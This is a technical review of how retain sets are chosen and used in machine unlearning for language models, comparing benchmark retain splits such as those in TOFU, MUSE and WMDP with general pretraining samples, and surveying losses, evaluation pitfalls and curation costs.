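# Choosing the retain set for machine unlearning: benchmark retain splits or a general pretraining sample

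## What a retain set does in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen part of its training data, while keeping its other abilities intact. Much of the demand is legal. European data-protection law lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and authors have gone to court over copyrighted books in training corpora. Developers also worry about safety, since a model may hold knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Deletion is hard because a language model keeps no separate record of each text. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) that the traces of a single sentence are spread across billions of weights, which also carry the rest of the model's knowledge. An update that removes one thing therefore tends to damage others. The retain set is the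 data developers use to limit this damage.

### Retraining as the ideal

The training data $D$ contains a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence must be removed. The full retain set is the rest, $D \setminus D_f$. The obvious way to honour a deletion request is to retrain from scratch on the full retain set, and the strict definition of unlearning uses the resulting model as its standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when it yields the same distribution over models as retraining on $D \setminus D_f$. They compare distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Unlearning is approximate when the distance between the two distributions, measured in either the weights or the models' answers, stays below some tolerance.

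A retrained model was never trained on the forget set, so it satisfies the definition trivially. But training corpora run to trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and predicts, and a developer would have to repeat the whole run for every new round of requests. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, notes that European law allows 30 days for each request. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) observes that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data, so they could not build the retrained model even with unlimited computing power. Practical methods therefore start from the existing model and train it a little further.

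The strict definition covers only part of what researchers call unlearning. A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology is not deleting a known list of documents, and Yoon and colleagues would call that something else, such as suppression. Most of the literature uses one word for both, and the training methods are largely the same. But when the target is knowledge, the full retain set is no longer clearly defined, because it becomes everything else the model knows. Peleg, Singh and colleagues stress in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) that nobody can enumerate this.

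### The two-part objective

Most methods adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(D_f;\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(D_r;\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model's behaviour on the retain data $D_r$ deteriorates or changes, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts in the total. Each training step takes a small batch from both sets and updates the weights to lower the total. Some retain losses compare the model with its original version. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) interprets the objective in that case as forgetting while staying close to the original model, with closeness measured on the retain data. A change that leaves the model's predictions on the retain texts the same therefore does not raise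 the retain loss, however much harm it does elsewhere, which is why the choice of retain data matters.

Three retain losses are common. Cross-entropy is ordinary language-model training, continued on the retain data:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a stretch of text, $y$ is the token that follows it, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. This loss trains the model to predict the retain text itself, so the model may become better at predicting that text than it was before.

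The KL loss compares the model with its own earlier state. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights,

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero while the two models predict alike and grows as they part. It exerts no force at the very start of training, because nothing has changed yet. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark of invented author biographies, use the formula in this direction, whereas Klochkov swaps the two distributions; for small changes the versions nearly coincide.

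The squared distance between hidden activations works inside the network. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the vector of activations that the model computes at some chosen layer for token $t$. For a retain text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens the loss is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares all three with a gradient-based measure of how much each term helps or harms retention. Cross-entropy and KL both helped, KL more strongly, and the paper recommends KL as the default. The activation loss behaved erratically. These results come from pairing each term with one forget loss, NPO, so they are weaker evidence of how the activation loss performs in the method it was designed for.

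### The forget losses

Gradient ascent, the simplest forget loss, flips the sign of the usual training loss so each step makes the forget text less likely. Gradient difference adds cross-entropy on retain data, which gives $-L_{\text{CE}}(D_f)+L_{\text{CE}}(D_r)$. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example to keep compute proportional to the size of the forget set.

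Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaces gradient ascent with a gentler loss:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the forget text drops below the original model's. An example that the model has already forgotten therefore has almost no effect on the update. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the factor shrinks, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

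Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set, and its loss does not use the output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The forget loss is the squared distance between $M_\theta(t)$ and $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed for the whole run and $c$ is a large scaling factor. Minimizing this loss makes the activations hard for later layers to use. RMU uses the activation distance above as its retain loss and updates only three layers.

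### Leaving the retain loss out

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the invented authors. The model's utility score quickly fell to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish. The score pools questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to a loss with no lower bound, since gradient ascent can increase prediction error without limit. In their worked example of a simple classifier, the gradient keeps a constant size even after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten label, so the weights keep changing.

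*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a shared competition, set a minimum utility score because gradient ascent could otherwise rank well by wrecking the model.

Lee and colleagues give the cleanest comparison because they ran two forget losses on the same news articles, each with and without a retain loss. Both columns below show how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, on a scale up to 100.

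| Forget loss | Retain loss | Questions on retain data | Questions on forget data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| Retrained model | – | 55.0 | 33.1 |
| Gradient ascent | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | cross-entropy | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Gradient ascent | KL | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| NPO | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | cross-entropy | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| NPO | KL | 45.4 | 49.0 |

NPO collapsed here too, despite its gentler gradient. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which the retain score fell below the retrained model's 55.0, so both models trained without a retain loss fell from at least 55.0 to zero within a single epoch. Adding a retain loss restored much of the lost knowledge, but also some of what the model was supposed to forget. Only gradient ascent with cross-entropy came down to the retrained model's level on the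 forget data, and it halved the retain score. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two epochs even with retain data in the objective, although methods that used such data still did better than those without.

The retain score in the table covers news articles that the model was recently trained on, and measures little of its general ability. Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU, a test of 57 school, university and professional subjects with four options per question, on which guessing earns 25%. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives MMLU results for many unlearning methods on the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, with Llama-3 models of three sizes. The original models scored 48.0%, 61.6% and 67.0%, and nearly every unlearned model stayed within two points of its original. The exception was one method on the largest model, which fell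 to 55.3%. A method can evidently leave MMLU scores almost unchanged and still do badly on knowledge close to the forget set.

### Three jobs under one name

The literature uses "retain set" for data that serve different purposes. In the objective above, it is training data. It can also be test data for checking whether the unlearned model still knows what it should, or data for training a reference model. TOFU and MUSE fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone, then measure how close unlearning brings the first copy to the second.

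Both benchmarks use one dataset for all of this, which is convenient but makes the results easy to misread. Peleg and colleagues show that training and testing on the same retain questions can be badly misleading. They used NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, with training data in the style of an earlier benchmark that reuses its retain questions as the test. On those questions, the unlearned model scored 76.5%, against 27.7% for the original. On new questions about topics just as close to the disaster, it scored 20.8%, against 36.0% for the original. The model had memorised its retain set and lost part of the surrounding knowledge. Peleg and colleagues' own dataset keeps the training and test questions separate.

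The jobs also have different requirements. A reference model must be trained on the full retain set, since leaving anything out would produce a different reference. This is feasible only because the benchmarks fine-tune on small collections. A test needs questions that the model did not train on, spread widely enough to detect damage wherever it occurs. Training data have to make harmful changes to the model show up in the retain loss, but they don't have to be complete or contain correct answers to every question a user might ask. The choice between a benchmark's retain split and a general text sample concerns this training data, so a developer can make it without changing the test or the reference model.

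### A small stand-in for the full retain set

In practice the training retain set is always a substitute for everything the model should keep. *CURaTE* (2026), which presents a method that needs no retain data, describes the set as a collection of representative examples of what the model should keep, and counts 3,800 of them for TOFU. These are all the TOFU examples outside a 5% forget set, but they are a tiny share of what the model was trained on because they include none of the pretraining corpus. Maini and colleagues did not use all 3,800 in unlearning, since they ran five epochs with one retain example for each of 200 forget examples and so drew retain examples at most 1,000 times.

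Developers of deployed models face the same gap on a larger scale. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lists storage, privacy and access as reasons the complete retain set is often unavailable, and builds an approximate one instead. Any such substitute works only if protecting a few texts also protects the rest, which is uncertain. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* notes that gradient difference depends on the size of the retain set and can generalise poorly to new examples.

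The two main candidates for the substitute are a topical retain split and a general pretraining sample. A topical retain split is a small dataset on the same subject as the forget set, usually supplied by the benchmark. For the Harry Potter books in MUSE, it consists of half a million tokens from a Harry Potter fan wiki. A general pretraining sample is a broad collection of ordinary text, such as the web pages in OpenWebText. The developer draws fresh batches from it regardless of what the model has to forget.

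## Why unlearning benchmarks use topic-matched retain splits

Topic-matched retain splits are largely a by-product of how researchers build benchmarks. To test unlearning, researchers need knowledge that a model certainly has and a clear boundary around the part it should forget. The knowledge just outside that boundary becomes the retain split. TOFU and MUSE follow this pattern closely, and WMDP follows it only loosely. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about famous people, supplies no retain data.

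### Four ways to divide the data

TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 attributes for each author, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and had it write the pairs. Because the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data are the model's only source of knowledge about them. The three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total) and keep the rest. The pairs for forgotten and retained authors come from the same prompt, have the same format, and differ only in which author they describe.

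MUSE uses real text. For its News half, Lee and colleagues randomly divided BBC articles from after August 2023 into forget and retain sets, so two articles about the same politician can land in different sets. For Books, they deliberately paired the Harry Potter novels with a different kind of text, the fan wiki, which represents knowledge of the subject that a model should keep after unlearning the novels. Each half has two retain sets with no text in common, one for computing the retain score and one for the retain loss. In Books, the scoring set has 0.5 million tokens of wiki text and the loss set has only 0.2 million.

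The MUSE paper gives two sizes for the Books forget set. An early comparison with TOFU lists 3.3 million tokens, but the dataset description and the appendix both list 1.1 million. In the appendix, 3.3 million is the size of the News forget set after Lee and colleagues enlarged it from 0.8 million tokens to test larger and repeated deletion requests. The early comparison almost certainly gives this News figure for Books by mistake. The table below uses the sizes from the main experiments.

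| Task | Forget set | Retain data for training | Retain data for scoring | Forget : retain, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1% | 40 pairs | 3,960 pairs | same pairs | 1 : 99 |
| TOFU 5% | 200 pairs | 3,800 pairs | same pairs | 1 : 19 |
| TOFU 10% | 400 pairs | 3,600 pairs | same pairs | 1 : 9 |
| MUSE-News | 0.8M tokens | 1.6M tokens | 1.6M tokens | 1 : 2 |
| MUSE-Books | 1.1M tokens | 0.2M tokens | 0.5M tokens | 1 : 0.2 |
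| RWKU | none | none | 11,379 neighbour questions | – |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 500, and none of the papers gives a reason for its ratio. The ratios result from how much text the designers had and how much of it they wanted a model to forget.

WMDP has no comparable ratio because models learn its hazardous knowledge in pretraining, so the retain set isn't what remains of a fine-tuning collection. Li and colleagues supplied general biology papers and passages from GitHub as subject-matched retain text, although Jin and colleagues list WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the corpus for the retain loss. Li and colleagues separate what to keep from what to forget by level of hazard. They want a model to keep general biology and basic computer security, but lose expert virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. They hope that removing this hazardous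 knowledge also removes the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to make smallpox, which they deliberately left out of the questions.

RWKU gives researchers only a name, such as Stephen King, and the original model, which they can use to generate text to unlearn from. Jin and colleagues left out forget text because providing private or copyrighted material again could leak it. They object to retain text because it is usually a tiny subset of the pretraining corpus, and any mismatch between the two can harm the model. This objection applies to every topical split in the table.

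However, they also test nearby knowledge. For each of 200 people, they followed the links on the person's Wikipedia page, filtered the linked subjects by popularity and with GPT-4's help, and wrote questions about subjects that were closely related to the person but not wholly about them. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

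### Reasons for the design

A retain split makes a retrained reference affordable, because building one takes only a short round of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. Their test of forgetting depends on this reference. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author they compute a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

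Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $A$ holds five wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents correct for the answers' length in tokens. The ratio is low when the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios for the whole forget set from the unlearned model and from a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A p-value below 0.05 means the two models are statistically distinguishable. On the 1% task, every baseline method had a p-value below 0.05.

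A model that produces gibberish can pass this test. It assigns tiny probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and its ratios may resemble the reference model's by chance. The benchmark therefore also needs to measure what the model retains.

Retain questions close to the forget set reveal damage that distant ones miss. TOFU tests the model on retained authors, real authors and world facts, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. When Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors with gradient difference, its score fell sharply on retained authors, fell less on real authors, and barely moved on world facts. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in knowledge from pretraining. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 100 people whom the model had to forget one at a time. None of the methods used retain data.

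| Method | Questions on the person | Neighbour questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| Training on made-up facts (DPO) | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| Steering the activations | 34.8 | 42.6 | 64.8 |

The MMLU score fell by less than two points in every case, while the neighbour score fell by 12 to 48 points. The smaller Phi-3 model lost less, but its neighbour score also fell much further than its MMLU score.

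Some of this loss may be legitimate. Thaker, Hu and colleagues object in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) that RWKU's scoring assumes a clean separation between the person and the neighbours. A model that had never read about Stephen King might well know less about the cast of *The Shining*, but measuring how much less would require a reference model retrained without the text about him.

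Even if the neighbour scores are sound, they only show that the *test* should include questions close to the forget set. Maini and colleagues think that text close in meaning to the forget set is also likely to make a good retain set for training, because neighbouring facts seem to be entangled in the weights. But they did not compare such text with any alternative.

Fixed splits also let researchers compare methods on equal terms. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed and attributes this to its standard tasks and metrics. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated unlearning with separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

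Maini and colleagues supplied the exact retain set in TOFU because existing methods performed badly even with it, and because they wanted to study the algorithms separately from the search for data. They did not intend this choice as advice about deployment, though the benchmark's wide use makes it easy to mistake for that. They expected finding a suitable retain set for a real request to be a problem in itself, and suggested that a later version of TOFU could forbid using the original retain set.

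### Scoring on familiar data

When a benchmark supplies the retain split, methods train either on the data used to compute the retain score or on very similar data. TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three each for retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a third of them come from the retain set itself. The harmonic mean is low whenever any one number is low, so a method that preserves the model's knowledge of the retained authors removes one of the most likely causes of a low score.

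Maini and colleagues' limit of one retain example per forget example reduces the overlap between the retain data used for unlearning and for evaluation. Under that limit, unlearning uses at most 200 of the 3,960 retain pairs in the 1% task and at most 2,000 of the 3,600 in the 10% task. Researchers who drop the limit can train on all of them. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* avoids the overlap by keeping 400 retain examples out of unlearning and using them for evaluation. MUSE has a second retain set for the same purpose.

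Holding examples back stops a method from memorising the answers, as happened in Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the Challenger disaster. But the held-back examples still look like the training examples. Every TOFU question-answer pair concerns a single author and, with rare exceptions, gives the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues exploited this with a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% in the 10% task, and it blocked no retain questions. A retrained model would not give a fixed refusal, so the filter does not meet TOFU's standard of forgetting, but it shows how little a method needs to learn to tell the forget and retain sets apart.

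Thaker and colleagues found a less deliberate case in WMDP. A method called ECO uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and corrupts the model's input when it detects one. The classifier was trained on test questions instead of the supplied text, and it scored perfectly. But the testing software adds a line naming the subject before each question, and the names of the subjects to be kept usually included "college", while those of the hazardous subjects did not. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

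### Questions that involve both sets

People can ask a model about forgotten and retained information in the same prompt. To test this, Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In their example, the retrained model, which is the reference for correct behavior, invents an answer about Nikolai Abilov, whom it has never encountered, and correctly names Adwoa Ampomah. A model that Thaker and colleagues had trained to answer "I don't know" about forgotten authors refused both questions. ECO let the whole prompt through, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about Abilov, which it should have been unable to answer.

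Both methods did well on retain questions alone but lost much of their score when a forget question was added. Gradient ascent, which many researchers treat as a weak baseline, started with a lower score, but that score stayed about the same.

For WMDP they made an even smaller change. They took MMLU questions, which a model should still be able to answer after unlearning, and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget text, leaving the correct option in place. They also removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The model unlearned with RMU fell 28 points overall, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks scored below chance in every category.

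RMU's forget loss is a likely explanation. It trains the model to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text, and a single hazardous term in the prompt may trigger them. The retain loss could prevent this only if the retain data contained such terms in harmless contexts.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with Thaker's, turned these tests into a benchmark called BLUR. It covers TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter, an earlier benchmark on the same novels as MUSE-Books. For each one they joined forget questions to unrelated retain questions:

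- TOFU supplied both halves of its 400 combined questions.
- For Harry Potter they wrote questions about ten other fiction series.
- For WMDP they turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and added 713 questions on college subjects from astronomy to sociology.
- For RWKU they had GPT-4o choose subjects unconnected with any of the 200 people, because they did not trust RWKU's own neighbour questions to be independent of the people the model had to forget.

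Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original model's answer to the same retain question it reproduces, measured by the longest sequence of words the two answers share. The table shows the two methods that include a KL retain loss.

| Benchmark | Gradient ascent + KL, retain question alone | Combined question | NPO + KL, retain question alone | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
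| TOFU | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| WMDP | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| RWKU | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

These large drops probably overstate the damage. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined questions, and a model answering two questions at once may word each answer differently or more briefly. In one of their examples, the original model begins with a statement about prime numbers when asked only about Euler's theorem, but with a different statement when a virology question is added. That second opening would match the first answer poorly even though no unlearning has taken place.

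The TOFU row is more trustworthy because fine-tuning has taught the model one particular answer to each question. Plain gradient ascent's score there barely changed, going from 0.32 to 0.31, so the two-part format does not by itself force a drop. With the retain loss, gradient ascent still scored higher on combined questions, 0.38 against 0.31 without it. On the other three benchmarks, the retain loss made little consistent difference.

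Results in BLUR also suggest that the "SARS-CoV-2" weakness is specific to RMU and similar methods rather than general to unlearning. Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong MMLU option with a term drawn at random from a long list of forget-set keywords. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% with RMU, but with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB it stayed within two points of the earlier scores or improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make the forgotten terms less probable, so a wrong option containing one is easier to reject.

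These results count less against topical retain splits than they might appear to. The model that refused both TOFU questions had trained on a topical split, but the RMU model had trained on WikiText, if Jin and colleagues describe the WMDP set-up correctly. Both failed when forget and retain material appeared together, and neither kind of retain data contains many examples of that. Adding some would be an obvious remedy, but neither group of researchers tried it.

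The benchmarks' designers had also warned against reading too much into their scores. Li and colleagues wrote that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, and Maini and colleagues listed kinds of unlearning that TOFU does not cover. Thaker and colleagues quote both warnings and direct much of their criticism at researchers who ignored them. They even recommend TOFU's central design feature, unlearning from fine-tuning data so that a retrained model can serve as the standard. That feature makes the paired questions informative. Without such a standard, the right answer can be unclear. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings* and had another model grade the unlearned models' answers. More than 80% of the answers scored below 3 out of 5 for accuracy about *The Lord of the Rings*. But Hu and colleagues concede that nobody knows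 how a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter should answer when asked to compare the two.

BLUR's last test is more directly relevant to the choice of training data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text at three distances from the forget set, none of which contained the answers to the forget questions. For Harry Potter, the texts were, from closest to most distant, about the character, about wizards and magic in general, and *lorem ipsum*, which is meaningless filler. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the overlap with the original model's answers to forget questions was 0.29. Fine-tuning on filler left it at 0.29, text about magic raised it to 0.35, and text about the character raised it to 0.49.

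On WMDP, the middle text was general college biology, much like the subject-matched retain data that Li and colleagues supplied. It raised the overlap from 0.12 to 0.17, but filler raised it to 0.15, so most of the gain may come from recovered fluency rather than recovered hazardous knowledge. Text closer to the forget set raised the overlap to 0.31. Very close retain data could cause similar relearning during unlearning, since each training step on it could restore some of what the forget loss removes. However, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned only after unlearning had finished, and the effect could be weaker while the forget loss is still active.

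## What it costs to build a retain split for a new task

Benchmarks come with a retain split, but a developer who receives a new unlearning request has to build one. Suppose a publisher asks for the removal of the *Hunger Games* novels. The task resembles MUSE-Books, but that benchmark's retain split is made of Harry Potter wiki pages, which would be off topic.

### From the request to a finished split

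The developer first has to decide what belongs in the forget set, because the retain split must not overlap with it. The publisher can supply the novels. But *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, which presents a benchmark for suppressing songs and books, points out that a requester may not know which other documents, quotations or near-duplicates in the training corpus help the model reproduce the text. Forget sets built by searching for matching words or passages often suppressed the text only weakly. A developer who overlooks the long quotations on a fan site might even put that site in the retain split.

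The next step is to collect related text. According to Klochkov, the retain half of MUSE-Books consists of random articles from a single fan wiki. For the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for ordinary computing terms such as "data structures" and "operating systems". For *The Hunger Games*, a developer could use its fan wiki, film reviews, and interviews with its author, Suzanne Collins. Such text usually doesn't exist for a private person who wants personal data deleted, so the developer would have to find or write text about similar people.

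The developer then removes any text that states the facts to be forgotten. WMDP's biology retain set, as described in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024), samples papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, but leaves out every paper in the forget set and excludes others by keyword. The keywords came from the categories of hazardous questions, one of which is viral vector research. Gene therapy also relies on viral vectors, so a harmless paper on it could be excluded. People chose the keywords and search terms, but a language model helped build the cybersecurity forget set by rating passages from 0 to 10 for offensive hacking content. Li and colleagues kept only the passages rated 9 or 10, and they describe no such check on the retain data.

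The retain split must also contain facts the model has already learned. TOFU and MUSE guarantee this by fine-tuning the model on the retain data, but a real request concerns knowledge from pretraining, so the developer has to test the model. With a KL loss, a fact the model hasn't learned mostly wastes space in the split. With cross-entropy, the unlearning run teaches the model that fact, which can inflate the retain score. *CURaTE* instead prompts GPT-4o to write questions simple enough for a small language model to answer. For TOFU, the original model's answers to such questions scored 0.62 for word overlap with the reference answers, against 0.97 on the retained authors. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap, but generating simple questions doesn't replace testing the model.

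If the retain and forget sets differ in format, a model could learn to tell them apart by form alone. Peleg and colleagues rephrase their retain training questions to match the style of the forget set. For the MUSE test questions, Lee and colleagues cut the source texts into excerpts and had GPT-4 write question-answer pairs for each. People should probably check the results. In one of the printed examples, the question is which spell is used to open things, and the answer given is "Portuguese". The wiki text apparently says that the spell's name is Portuguese for "open".

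Finally, the developer sets some examples aside for testing. RETURN, a benchmark about real people with Wikipedia pages, has 20 question-answer pairs per person. In its version of this benchmark, *CURaTE* assigns ten pairs about each target to the forget set, five to retain training and five to a held-out test set.

### Drawing the boundary

Filtering is the hardest step because related text tends to repeat the forgotten content. A wiki page about Katniss is largely plot summary, and a film review retells the opening. A filter on "Katniss" and "Panem" would remove both, but it would also remove botany pages, because katniss is a common name for a water plant, and history pages about *panem et circenses*, the Latin phrase for "bread and circuses" that Panem is named after. It would also remove many articles about the films' actors.

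These pages hold the knowledge that most needs protection, as Jin and colleagues showed with their neighbour questions. A looser filter would keep the pages but leave some plot facts in the split, so the retain loss would reinforce facts that the forget loss is meant to remove. Even a filter that catches every stated fact may not be enough, because *BLUR* found that models can relearn forgotten material from closely related text.

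Before any filter can run, someone has to decide whether the plot facts must go too, and that depends on the request. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark in which several sources share some of their facts, counts a fact that appears in both forget and retain documents as knowledge to keep. This fits the strict definition of unlearning, because a model retrained without the novels would still learn much of the plot from reviews. Under this definition, the developer can leave the plot summaries in and filter out only copied passages. A publisher worried about verbatim copying might accept this. But Lee and colleagues note that an author may also want the model to lose the facts in the books, and someone who asks for the deletion of a home address wants it gone wherever it appears.

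### How much the two halves overlap

Researchers disagree about how much the forget and retain data in existing benchmarks overlap. *BLUR* calls them highly disjoint, whereas Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, attribute lost retain performance on MUSE to overlap between the two. They added a filter to eleven unlearning methods. The original model drafts an answer, and the filter rejects it if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. Averaged over the methods, the retain score fell from 0.569 to 0.380 on News and from 0.420 to 0.400 on Books. Tiwary and colleagues think that shared names, phrasing and themes led the filter to reject correct answers to retain questions.

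But they did not measure the overlap, and their results only partly support the explanation. The average fall on Books was small, but scores for individual methods changed a lot in both directions. Seven methods lost retain performance, including gradient difference, which dropped from 0.642 to 0.381, while RMU rose from zero to 0.395 because it had previously lost all retain performance. The same comparison of likelihoods also separated forget data from retain data almost perfectly in their audit, with an average score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Frequent false alarms are hard to reconcile with that score unless the model's drafts differ substantially from the benchmark's own answers.

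Tiwary and colleagues attribute the overlap to the size of the forget set, which they say is as large as the retain set. *Unilogit* (2025) counts 3,554 forget passages and 3,555 retain passages in News, which matches that ratio, but its unlearning runs use only 889 of the forget passages. A larger forget set contains more names that could recur in the retain set, but its size alone is weak evidence of how many do.

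It is also unclear whether the forget and retain sets overlap more in MUSE's Books half or its News half. *GROM* (2026), a method that edits a model without gradient training, treats Books as more entangled because the wiki and the novels share a fictional universe. It therefore weights the retain data at 80 on Books and 11 on News. But the random split of News also leaves related articles in both sets, which may partly explain why the retrained model in Lee and colleagues' experiments could answer some questions about articles it had never seen. Partly matching wording also raises that model's score, so the score can't be used to measure overlap.

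Dang and colleagues measured the overlap between WMDP's retain and forget sets. They sampled 1,000 documents from each set and calculated the average share of a retain document's words, and of its adjacent word pairs, that also occur in a forget document.

| WMDP subject | Single words shared | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

The biology overlap remains even after the keyword exclusion. Words like "the" must account for some of it, and without a figure for unrelated text it is hard to judge how high these numbers are. Dang and colleagues also used these retain sets to train Adaptive RMU, their variant of RMU, and it almost stopped working. They tried 29 layers of the model in turn. At 26 of them, the score on hazardous biology stayed within two points of the original, and at the other three, MMLU fell by 20 to 29 points. They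 suspect the overlap is the cause, but they kept the settings from their WikiText runs, so a lower retain weight might have helped.

*RapidUn* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect, because it varied the overlap while keeping the amount of retain data and the training settings fixed. It used text embeddings to measure how similar each retain text was to its closest forget text, and raised the average similarity from 0.20 to 0.75. Perplexity on clean text (lower is better) rose from 45.2 to 48.5, about 7%, for the baseline method and from 44.4 to 45.1 for *RapidUn*'s own. The test did not measure the effect on neighbouring knowledge, which is the main reason for using a topical split.

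### Amounts of data and delay

*CURaTE* counts the retain examples that existing methods needed on four benchmarks, 6,594 in all. The last column of the table gives their origin.

| Benchmark | Retain examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| RETURN | 150 | Five existing question-answer pairs for each of 30 people |
| TOFU | 3,800 | Pairs about invented authors outside the forget set |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | GPT-4o, with the forget questions as a starting point |
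| ScienceQA | 1,827 | Existing questions on science topics not yet forgotten |

The paper argues that gathering enough good data can take a long time, which delays removal and leaves sensitive information exposed for longer. It gives no hours or costs to support this, and its four benchmarks are a weak test of the claim because three already contained suitable examples and a language model wrote the rest. The TOFU figure may also overstate the need, since the paper describes using a retain set of only 400 pairs in its experiments.

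Training on a retain split adds very little computation time. On RETURN, gradient difference took 229.5 seconds per round of requests, while gradient ascent alone took 195.6. Any serious delay must therefore come from curating the split, and a few days of curation would fit within the 30-day legal limit. Delay is a stronger objection for a leaked password or a newly discovered set of weapon instructions, where a single day of exposure could matter.

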